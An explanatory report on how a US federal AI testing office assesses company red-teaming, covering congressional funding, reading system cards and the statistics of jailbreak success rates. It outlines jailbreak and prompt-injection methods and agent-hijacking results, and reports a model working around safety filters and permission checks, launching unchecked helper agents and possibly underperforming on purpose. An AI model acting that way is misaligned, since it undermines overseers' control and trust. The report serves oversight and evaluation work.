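# Government assessment of company AI red-teaming, and what Congress would need to provide

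## Company red-teaming and the federal office that receives the results

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find harmful abilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The name "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, red-team them before release and describe the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model about its abilities, tests and safeguards.

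A small office in the U.S. Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) receives companies' red-teaming results and runs its own tests. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has had two other names since 2023, and this report uses "the Center" for all three. Companies work with it voluntarily. A company's red-team result may be the best available evidence about a dangerous model, or it may show only that a few people tried for a week and gave up. Determining which is true takes skill, access, money and sometimes legal power, much of which only Congress can provide.

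### How a red-team exercise runs

Whether a new model would help someone break into a corporate network is too broad a question to test directly, so a company's team divides it into tasks. The Center divides its own cyber testing into finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and automating the steps of an operation, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025. A company taking a similar approach might ask the model to find a known flaw in a program, then ask it to write code that exploits the flaw, then let it operate on its own in a practice network to see how far it gets.

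Red-teaming has to answer two questions, and each needs a different version of the model. To find out whether the model can do harmful tasks such as hacking, testers want a version that does not refuse, because a refusal hides what the model is able to do. They also need to know whether an attacker can get the product as sold to do those tasks, which they test on the version customers will use, with every filter running. A model that fails all the hacking tasks hardly needs safeguards against hacking, but one that passes them all may still be reasonable to sell if its safeguards hold.

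The next step is the attack, which may be carried out by the company's own security staff, contracted specialists, or another AI model that writes and revises thousands of attack prompts. (The Center does both manual and automated red-teaming of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.) Attackers test the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that coax a model into giving what it was trained to refuse. For example, an attacker might pose as a student on a security course or split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Attackers also test agents with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. They continue until they succeed or run out of time, money or patience, so a failure to break the model shows only that it withstood that level of effort.

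Someone then has to grade the outputs. Exploit code is easy to grade because a grader can run it against a test machine and see whether it works. Written advice is harder because an expert has to judge whether it would have helped a real attacker or only sounded useful. Experts are slow and expensive, so companies often use another model instead. The Center includes this kind of automated scoring among the practices it still needs to assess.

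If the attacks worked, the company fixes what it can, by further training, a new filter or closer monitoring, and tests again. A fix can block the exact wording that succeeded but miss the same trick in other words, so a serious retest includes attacks that the people who built the fix have not seen. The company then writes up what it tried, how often the attacks worked and what it concludes.

### Who ran the test

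Evidence about a model comes from the company's own tests, from outsiders whom the company chooses, or from government.

Relying on the company alone is a problem because it chooses the tests, the testers, when testing stops and what the public gets to read. It also earns money from the release, which the tests might delay. Its report can mislead even if everything in it is true. A team that stops testing because the launch is the next day can truthfully report that it found no way past the safeguards, but a reader of the system card cannot know what another week of testing would have found.

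There is good reason to take a company's evidence about its own model seriously. The company knows the model better than anyone. It has the training records, a version of the model without refusals, logs of how people misused earlier models, and engineers who can say whether a strange output is a fluke. It also has reason to look for faults, since a model that helps with a notorious break-in will bring lawsuits and lose customers, and a fault costs less to fix before release than after. An outsider with an ordinary account and two weeks might well find less. These advantages are a weaker reason to rely on company evidence alone, because a reader of the final summary can't check the company's competence or motive. The company also has less reason to look for harms that fall on strangers and leave no trail than for harms that people would trace back to it.

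Outside testers bring skills the company may lack, and they have less of a stake in the launch. But the company still decides whom to invite, what to show them and for how long, and it may have a say over what they publish. Outside testers will soon produce more evidence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

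Government testers do not depend on the company for fees or repeat business, and they can draw on knowledge that no private firm has. In November 2024 the Center set up a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But the Center has no right of access to companies' models. NIST lists assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose developers published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The Center can examine those models without asking permission, but to examine an American model kept behind a company's servers, it needs an agreement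 that the company is free not to sign.

Even when government testers get access to a model, the company may be the public's only source for what they found. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both companies' cards listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute, the Center's British counterpart, but none found by the Center. Transformer took this as a sign that the British were better at the work. That may be right, but the cards alone are not enough to establish it. The Center may have found little or reported its findings privately, or the companies may have left them out.

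Other industries rely less than AI does on the manufacturer's word. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. For AI, President Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

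### The Center and its three names

The Center began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and put NIST in charge. The Institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide testing environments for outside researchers. It would also work with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain's.

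Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, according to an account of federal AI policy by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, but the Institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "Safety" from the name and complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the Center industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It also gave the Center new duties, which were studying rivals' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The new list of duties omitted content authentication and the testing environments for researchers.

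The Center kept its power to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, which matters more for red-teaming than the rhetoric does. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A company's finding that its model helps with hacking clearly fits that instruction. A finding that the model deceives its operators fits less clearly, because the list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. The words "such as" before the examples allow the Center to consider other risks, but nothing requires it to.

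The office's second name change was a change in vocabulary, made after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order has left some agencies confused (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October 12 Reuters was using the new name, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

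The Center has stayed inside NIST throughout, an agency that measures things and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST is a sensible home for people who design tests, but being there also means the Center cannot order a company to do anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found that Congress had enacted no law giving broad authority to regulate AI, and the bills that would change this are still pending. As Transformer put it, no frontier company and no other part of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the Center.

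### Assessing a result and approving a model

Suppose a company claims that skilled attackers, given 500 hours, never got working exploit code past its safeguards. An assessor would check whether the evidence supports that claim, including who the attackers were, what they tried, who graded the outputs, and whether anyone else could repeat the work. The decision to approve the model for release depends partly on that assessment, but also on the model's benefits, what rival models already offer attackers, and how much risk the public should bear.

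An official can also make the second decision with little regard for the first, and something like this seems to have happened in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic's models went offline. The Center had apparently tested the model only days before, and its head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, a contest among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome, and the test results had little influence. Parts of that account are tentative, but it suggests that even a sound assessment can go unused when no rule connects it to the decision.

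The bills now before Congress or circulating in draft differ on whether there should be such a rule. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would let the government block dangerous models. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would instead establish the Center permanently in law but deny it any regulatory or enforcement power. It would also bar every level of government from using information that a company shares with the Center to regulate the related activity. Companies and politicians have more reason to pressure testers if the findings can stop a launch, but can safely ignore them if they can't.

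### How Congress equips an agency

Lutnick could rewrite the Center's mission in a press statement because no statute sets that mission. Congress can start by writing it into law. An enabling statute creates an office and states its duties, which a later Secretary cannot drop without going back to Congress. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and three months to appoint a director. The director's duties would include evaluating AI systems, making voluntary testing agreements and supporting standards for how to test. The committee advanced the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

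Funding takes two more steps, an authorization that permits spending, commonly up to a stated sum, and an appropriation that provides the money. As Saturno (2023) writes in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide for members of Congress, "By itself, however, an authorization does not provide funding". Different committees handle the two steps. The authorizing committees write the law behind a programme and suggest a figure, but the money comes through 12 appropriation acts, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Congress could then appropriate all, part or none of that, and the Center's legal duties would remain in force even if it had no money to carry them out.

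Congress can also fund an office it has not authorized. It appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for fiscal 2026, although the Center has no founding statute. This is lawful because the requirement to authorize first is an internal rule of the House and Senate, and an appropriation that passes without prior authorization is itself legal authority to spend the money. But such funding is less secure. In the House, past appropriations do not count as authorization for future ones, and any member may object to an unauthorized item and get it struck from the bill, unless the House has waived the rule. The Center may be safe from that objection, since the House accepts broad authority in existing law as authorization and NIST already has a statutory role in AI.

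Authorizations can also expire. H.R. 9363 would expire five years after enactment, so if it became law in December 2026, it would end in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. A sunset like this forces Congress to look at the office again, but it also allows opponents to end the office by not acting to renew it.

Congress's remaining tool is oversight, through hearings, letters, investigations by the Government Accountability Office, and reports required by statute. Some of this needs no new law. In August 2026, for example, members of Congress began asking why the Center had stopped publishing its reports on certain models. H.R. 9363 would require the Secretary of Commerce to send the responsible House and Senate committees the Center's budget, the goals and metrics for judging its work, and an account of any staffing gaps within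 90 days of each presidential budget.

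## Reading a company's red-team report

Before an evaluator at the Center can judge a red-team report, someone has to establish what the company is claiming. "The model did not produce working exploit code" could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the safeguards stopped the testers, or that the model never wrote such code without being asked. Each claim needs its own evidence, because good evidence for one may provide almost no support for the others.

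### Claims about ability, safeguards and tendency

When a company reports that its model cannot do something, it is making a claim about ability. Testers check this claim on a version that does not refuse, and they have to try hard to bring out everything the model can do, with better prompts, more tools, further training or more computing time. Evaluators call this elicitation. One success proves that the model can do the task, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used it badly or that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI acknowledged that test scores can understate ability in its 2025 report on its o3 model, writing that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities" (quoted in Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

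Often the main question is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers measure this in uplift studies, where they give some people the model, leave others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. These studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing frontier models, according to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026).

When a company makes a claim about safeguards, it is claiming that attackers cannot get certain outputs from the model. Testers check this on the product as sold. A test can support the claim only for attackers with a given level of skill, set of tools and number of hours. The result also depends on the model's ability. If the model can't write an exploit at all, attackers will fail to get one even without filters, so the test doesn't show whether the filters work. An evaluator therefore wants to see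 the same tasks run on a version without safeguards. If that version completes the tasks and the protected one doesn't, the safeguards are probably the reason.

The last kind of claim is about tendency. The company claims that the model does not do something unprompted, such as delete a user's files or lie about having finished a job. Attackers are little help in testing this, since the claim is about how the model behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. The company needs to test the model on a large amount of realistic work, monitor it well enough to notice incidents, and count both the incidents and the opportunities for them. A behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 tasks will probably not appear in a test of 500, but customers may give the model millions of tasks.

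*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, notes that readers often can't tell why a model scored low. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have elicited it poorly, or safeguards that nobody seriously attacked may have held the score down. Some companies report results only for the version with safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

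### Ten questions to ask

Once the claim is clear, ten questions help readers judge how far the evidence supports it. Several are adapted from STREAM and from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED).

1. Which version of the model, and of its safeguards, did the testers use? Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, shows how much this can matter. When Fable's filters detected hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. Fable therefore scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos scored far ahead of it on skills such as exploit development.
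2. What attacker did the company have in mind? Safeguards that defeat a bored teenager may not slow down a foreign intelligence service.
3. Who were the testers, how long did they work, and with what tools? Failure by someone who has never written an exploit is weak evidence. Hours usually tell more than attempts, because a tester can paste in dozens of old jailbreaks before lunch.
4. How hard did they try to elicit the ability? Scores can move a good deal with the prompts, the computing time and the software that lets a model use tools.
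5. Why did they stop? If the team planned a number of attempts and made them all, the total is informative. If a launch date cut the testing short, the total means much less.
6. Who or what decided that an attempt had failed? A model that grades by looking for refusals may pass an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives half the recipe. ISED recommends that people spot-check such grading and that evaluators disclose how much of it they checked.
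7. What is the result compared with? A score of 60% means little until the reader knows what a human expert scores. An earlier model is a useful comparison too, but it shows only whether things got better or worse.
8. What did the company leave out? The omission might be a failed run, an attack that worked on a draft version or an outside tester who disagreed with the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.
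9. What changed after the test? Further training can weaken a refusal, and a new filter can strengthen one, so results from an old version may not carry over.
10. What result would have changed the release decision? If the company can't name one, the test may have had no bearing on the decision. The answer is worth more if the company wrote it down beforehand.

A company may have evidence that it leaves out of its public system card, because publishing successful jailbreaks would show readers how to repeat them. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that has to fix the problem. A government evaluator should expect to see more than the public does, and should first ask the company for anything missing from the card.

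### Three hundred attempts and no successes

Suppose a company sends the Center a short report on an unreleased model. According to the report, ten testers made 300 attempts to get prohibited hacking help, and none succeeded. The company concludes that its "safeguards are robust".

The report makes a claim about safeguards but gives only two numbers and a verdict, which leaves all ten questions open. Two very different teams could truthfully have written it. The testers might have been exploit developers who worked for a month with automated attack tools and counted each new line of attack, lasting most of a day, as one attempt. Or they might have been temporary staff who each spent an afternoon copying 30 jailbreaks from a web forum into a model already trained to resist those same jailbreaks.

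An "attempt" could mean one message, a long conversation or a whole attack plan. Ten people who share an office and swap ideas may also have tried the same few tricks repeatedly, in which case their 300 attempts are much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated ones. Even 300 unrelated failures would leave some chance of success on the next try. "None succeeded" depends on a grader and a definition of success that the reader never sees. There is also no comparison with a version without safeguards, so the model may simply be bad at hacking.

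"Robust" is the weakest part of the claim because it describes safeguards in general, whereas the testing covered one group of people over an unknown period. The evidence might support a much more specific claim, that ten testers with stated experience spent a stated number of hours attacking a named version of the model and did not obtain a defined kind of help.

The evaluator can't yet tell whether the safeguards are good or bad, but most of the missing facts should be in the company's logs. The evaluator should first ask for the version, the testers' background and hours, the definition of an attempt and the grading instructions. If the company can't produce those within a few days, it probably didn't record them, and then nobody, including the company, knows what the 300 attempts showed.

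### A real system card

Real reports are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two models share the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

The summary includes claims of each kind. On ability, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On safeguards, Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable. On tendency, its monitoring of internal use found Mythos working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper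 agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored.

The card is mostly clear about which versions were tested. Each section identifies which of the two models it covers, and the tests used the final models unless a section notes otherwise. But the card is inconsistent about Mythos's safeguards. The summary describes them as "more permissive", while the explanation of the tests describes the model as having none. Anthropic also has a separate "helpful-only" version that does have none. An evaluator should ask which of these produced each ability score, because a leftover safeguard can lower a score. The outside tests complicate this further because Anthropic gave testers different iterations of the model, some trained against harmful answers and some not.

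Anthropic's carefully worded claim about jailbreaks covers only what the company found at the highest level of a severity scale, so it doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks. To assess the claim, the evaluator needs to know how "critical" is defined, who searched for jailbreaks, for how long, with what tools, and why they stopped. The evaluator can start with the card's account of robustness testing, which covers Anthropic's own tests and outsiders' tests separately.

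The 0.01% figure should be reported with the total number of outputs. In a million outputs, it would allow up to 99 incidents. It also counts only the incidents that monitoring caught, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That seems fair, and it justifies reading the low rate with some caution.

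The most revealing question here is what would have changed the decision. In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its own thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning scores were too high to tell models apart, and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt the test, but if a company can set a result aside after seeing it, readers need to know what result it would have accepted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic does sometimes revise its judgments against its own interest. In the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests.

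The card already describes an older product. Anthropic released the next versions on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Evidence about 5.1 applies to them only as far as someone has checked that it does.

### How companies' reports have scored

In a more systematic review, Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers considered only public reports on frontier models from companies that had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. These were some of the most detailed reports of the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

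For most of the chemical and biological tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were satisfied or partly satisfied for at least one test in any report, but only eight were ever fully satisfied. Individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a test on biological risk. The best score for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google's it was 5 of 19.

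No report met seven of the criteria. None had a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission, which the tenth question also covers, matters most to a government that has to decide whether a test could have produced an unfavorable result.

Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, and a reader could see that it had improved a little. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

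The study acknowledges its limits. It covers only three reports, all now old, and other people might score the same criteria differently. It also leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, because STREAM excludes them. The scores are evidence about how companies report benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Red-team reports may well be worse, since they have more to describe, but this study can't establish that.

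### The standards and what they leave out

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM's 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover what threat a test relates to, how the company built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and human experts performed, and how the company reached its conclusion. A company that can't safely publish a detail may show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government AI institute for this role. The Center could take on the role under its existing voluntary agreements, if the company is willing.

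The standard applies to reporting alone. A company could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks.

The government's guidance is spread across several NIST drafts. AI 800-1 covers how developers should manage the risk of deliberate misuse, and its second draft was open for comment until March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page. AI 800-2 followed in January 2026 and covers automated benchmarks, from choosing them to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as voluntary and says guidelines for other kinds of test will follow. AI 800-3 covers the statistics. NIST released a separate draft on uplift studies on November 24, 2026, with comments due by February 22, 2027, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

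The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten member governments include the United States and Britain, published further advice for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 but excludes red-teaming of safeguards, tests of tendency, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. So the most detailed guidance covers automated tests of ability, which are the easiest to standardise, and an evaluator reading a claim about jailbreaks gets much less help.

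Results from two companies still can't be compared, partly because companies report them differently. Anthropic reported jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 by severity. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Both statements may be true, and both companies did internal and external testing, but readers can't tell from these statements which model is harder to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been strong or weak, and Anthropic's severity scale doesn't measure improvement.

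Even when companies use the same test, the version they choose may hide a model's progress. In 2025 all three companies studied by Reed and colleagues used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a substantial improvement that readers of OpenAI's report would not have seen.

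Making every tester use identical prompts would solve only part of this. The International Network advises evaluators to grade all models in the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. This reasoning applies even more strongly to red-teaming, because good attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. A fair comparison would probably keep the attackers' skill, hours and tools the same, along with the definition of success, and let the attackers choose their attacks. No company can arrange such a comparison for its rivals' unreleased models, but the Center could if the companies agreed.

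### Whether it is too early for a standard form

ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage gaming or limit innovation. The worry is reasonable because red-teaming is young. If the government had fixed a procedure in 2023, it might have required testers to type jailbreaks into a chat window, which is a poor test of an agent that can browse the web and run code. Companies would then train for the official test. NIST is still trying out different approaches. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's August 2026 draft, AI 200-2, as a method for organisations to build their own evaluations, and contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". The method may produce better tests for each organisation, but it won't make their results easier to compare.

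But a government can standardise reports long before it standardises tests. For example, it could require companies to state how many hours their testers spent, which would not freeze the method the way requiring 500 hours would. Clinical trials have long had reporting guidelines, known as CONSORT, and researchers still invent new kinds of trial. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent and call their own standard "version 1" because they expect to revise it. Better reports would also speed up the choice of methods, since nobody can learn which attacks or how many hours are enough while companies don't disclose what they used.

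A reporting form could still distort how companies test. A box for "number of attempts" will encourage companies to make many low-effort attempts, and they may favor tests that are easy to describe over more useful ones. These are reasons to keep the form short and factual, leave room for explanation, and revise it every year or so. Writing the form into a statute would be unwise because Congress might not revisit it for a decade. Congress could instead require companies to report and let the Center keep the form up to date.

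The Center already has a template for evaluation reports, which ISED recommends as an example, but the Center cannot make a company fill one in. H.R. 9363 would have the Center support standards for testing but deny it regulatory power, so the company behind the 300 attempts could still report only two numbers and the word "robust".

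## Calculating what the reported numbers support

Suppose the company behind the 300 failed attempts satisfies the evaluator that the testers were skilled, that they attacked the version customers will use, and that each attempt was a complete attack plan. The success rate could still be above zero, but the evaluator can now use the 300 failures to calculate a limit on how high it could be.

### The upper bound from a clean test

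Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds, and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, 300 straight failures would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the evaluator can reasonably rule out 2%. At p = 0.5% they would happen about 22% of the time, which is far too often to rule out. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

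upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by n, gives 1%. The bound is the highest rate still compatible with the result, and the true rate may be far lower. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is under 1%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

The company can therefore claim that its safeguards stop at least about 99% of attempts like these. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Most public test sets are too small to show either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. That model would have a 73% chance of a perfect result on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful prompts.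 The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect result on it would show only that the failure rate is below 0.14%.

The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card, reported that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% at 95% confidence.

Evaluators also can't rank models when tests find no failures. Two thousand runs per model typically produce none, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), so an evaluator can't tell whether extra security training made failures rarer. The paper proposes partly reversing the effect of the training until failures become common enough to count, then using those counts to estimate how often the fully trained model fails. This method requires access to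 the scores the model gives each possible next word.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So the 300 clean attempts can't rule out that an attacker who scripts 100 attempts would probably succeed.

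Real success rates climb more slowly than the formula implies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, where the formula would have given 38% and 99%. The likely reason is that p varies from one target to another. If attacks succeed often on some tasks and rarely on others, the early attempts succeed on most of the easy tasks, leaving mostly hard ones for the later attempts.

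An evaluator therefore needs success rates measured at several numbers of attempts, since the single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate the others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that the attack with the higher success rate on one attempt may have the lower rate after many. Because running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, the paper fits a curve to results from fewer attempts and uses it to predict the success rate at higher numbers.

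An attack's success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for one type of attack on Claude Opus 4.6. The attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent working through a graphical screen, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts when extra safeguards were on. Averaging the two settings would overstate the attack's success rate in the coding environment and understate it for the graphical agent.

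### Missed successes and similar attempts

The 1% bound also holds only if the grader noticed every success. Let s be the share of real successes that the grader catches. The evaluator then sees successes at a rate of s × p, so the clean result limits s × p to 0.99%. If s is 80%, the bound on p rises to 0.99% ÷ 0.8, or about 1.24%.

The company has to measure s, perhaps by slipping 50 known successes into the transcripts and counting how many the grader finds. If the grader finds 40, s could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%, and a cautious evaluator would use 66%, which gives a bound of 1.5%. The planted examples also have to resemble what attackers really get, because graders' error rates can differ between types of response, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. For example, a grader that catches every complete recipe may miss help spread over several innocent-looking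 answers.

Correlation between attempts does more damage. The company's ten testers made 30 attempts each, and one person's attempts tend to resemble one another. Let m be the number of attempts per tester, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the outcomes of one tester's attempts. It is 0 if they are no more alike than attempts by different people, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

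design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Dividing 300 by 3.9 gives an effective sample of about 77 attempts, which raises the bound to about 3.8%. If the grader also misses a fifth of successes, the bound rises to about 4.8%, nearly five times the original figure.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. The evaluator can't check it against the company's data, because when every attempt fails there are no differences between testers from which to estimate ρ. The evaluator therefore has to take a value from exercises in which some attacks worked. A company can reduce the problem by spreading the attempts over more testers. If 100 testers made the same 300 attempts, three each, the same ρ would give a design effect of 1.2 and a bound of about 1.2%.

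Repeated rounds of testing can mislead too. Suppose a company patches its model after each successful attack and starts a new round, but none of the patches works. If 1% of attempts succeed on average, a round of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding no successful attack. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such clean round is about 40%. A report on the clean round alone would be accurate, but the 1% upper bound calculated from it could not be relied on.

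### Attackers who learn

All these corrections assume that future attacks will resemble those already tried. An attacker who studies the model may fail 200 times, find a weakness and then succeed nearly every time. No formula can predict that later success rate from the first 200 failures. A red-team result describes the attacks that the testers tried, in the proportions in which they tried them.

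The Center demonstrated this in a January 2025 study of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The study tested agents running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting such attacks. On a public test called AgentDojo, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the Center and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for.

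The model was the same before and after. More runs of the old attacks would only have narrowed the error bar around 11%, a figure that did not measure the risk from a determined attacker.

The study also found that trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate on five selected tasks from 57% to 80%. The average hides large differences between tasks, and attacks succeeded less often on some of the most harmful tasks than on the harmless ones. CAISI therefore suggests reporting each task separately.

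*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a much larger public competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios, so a report could give its failure rate as 0.5% of attempts or 35% of scenarios.

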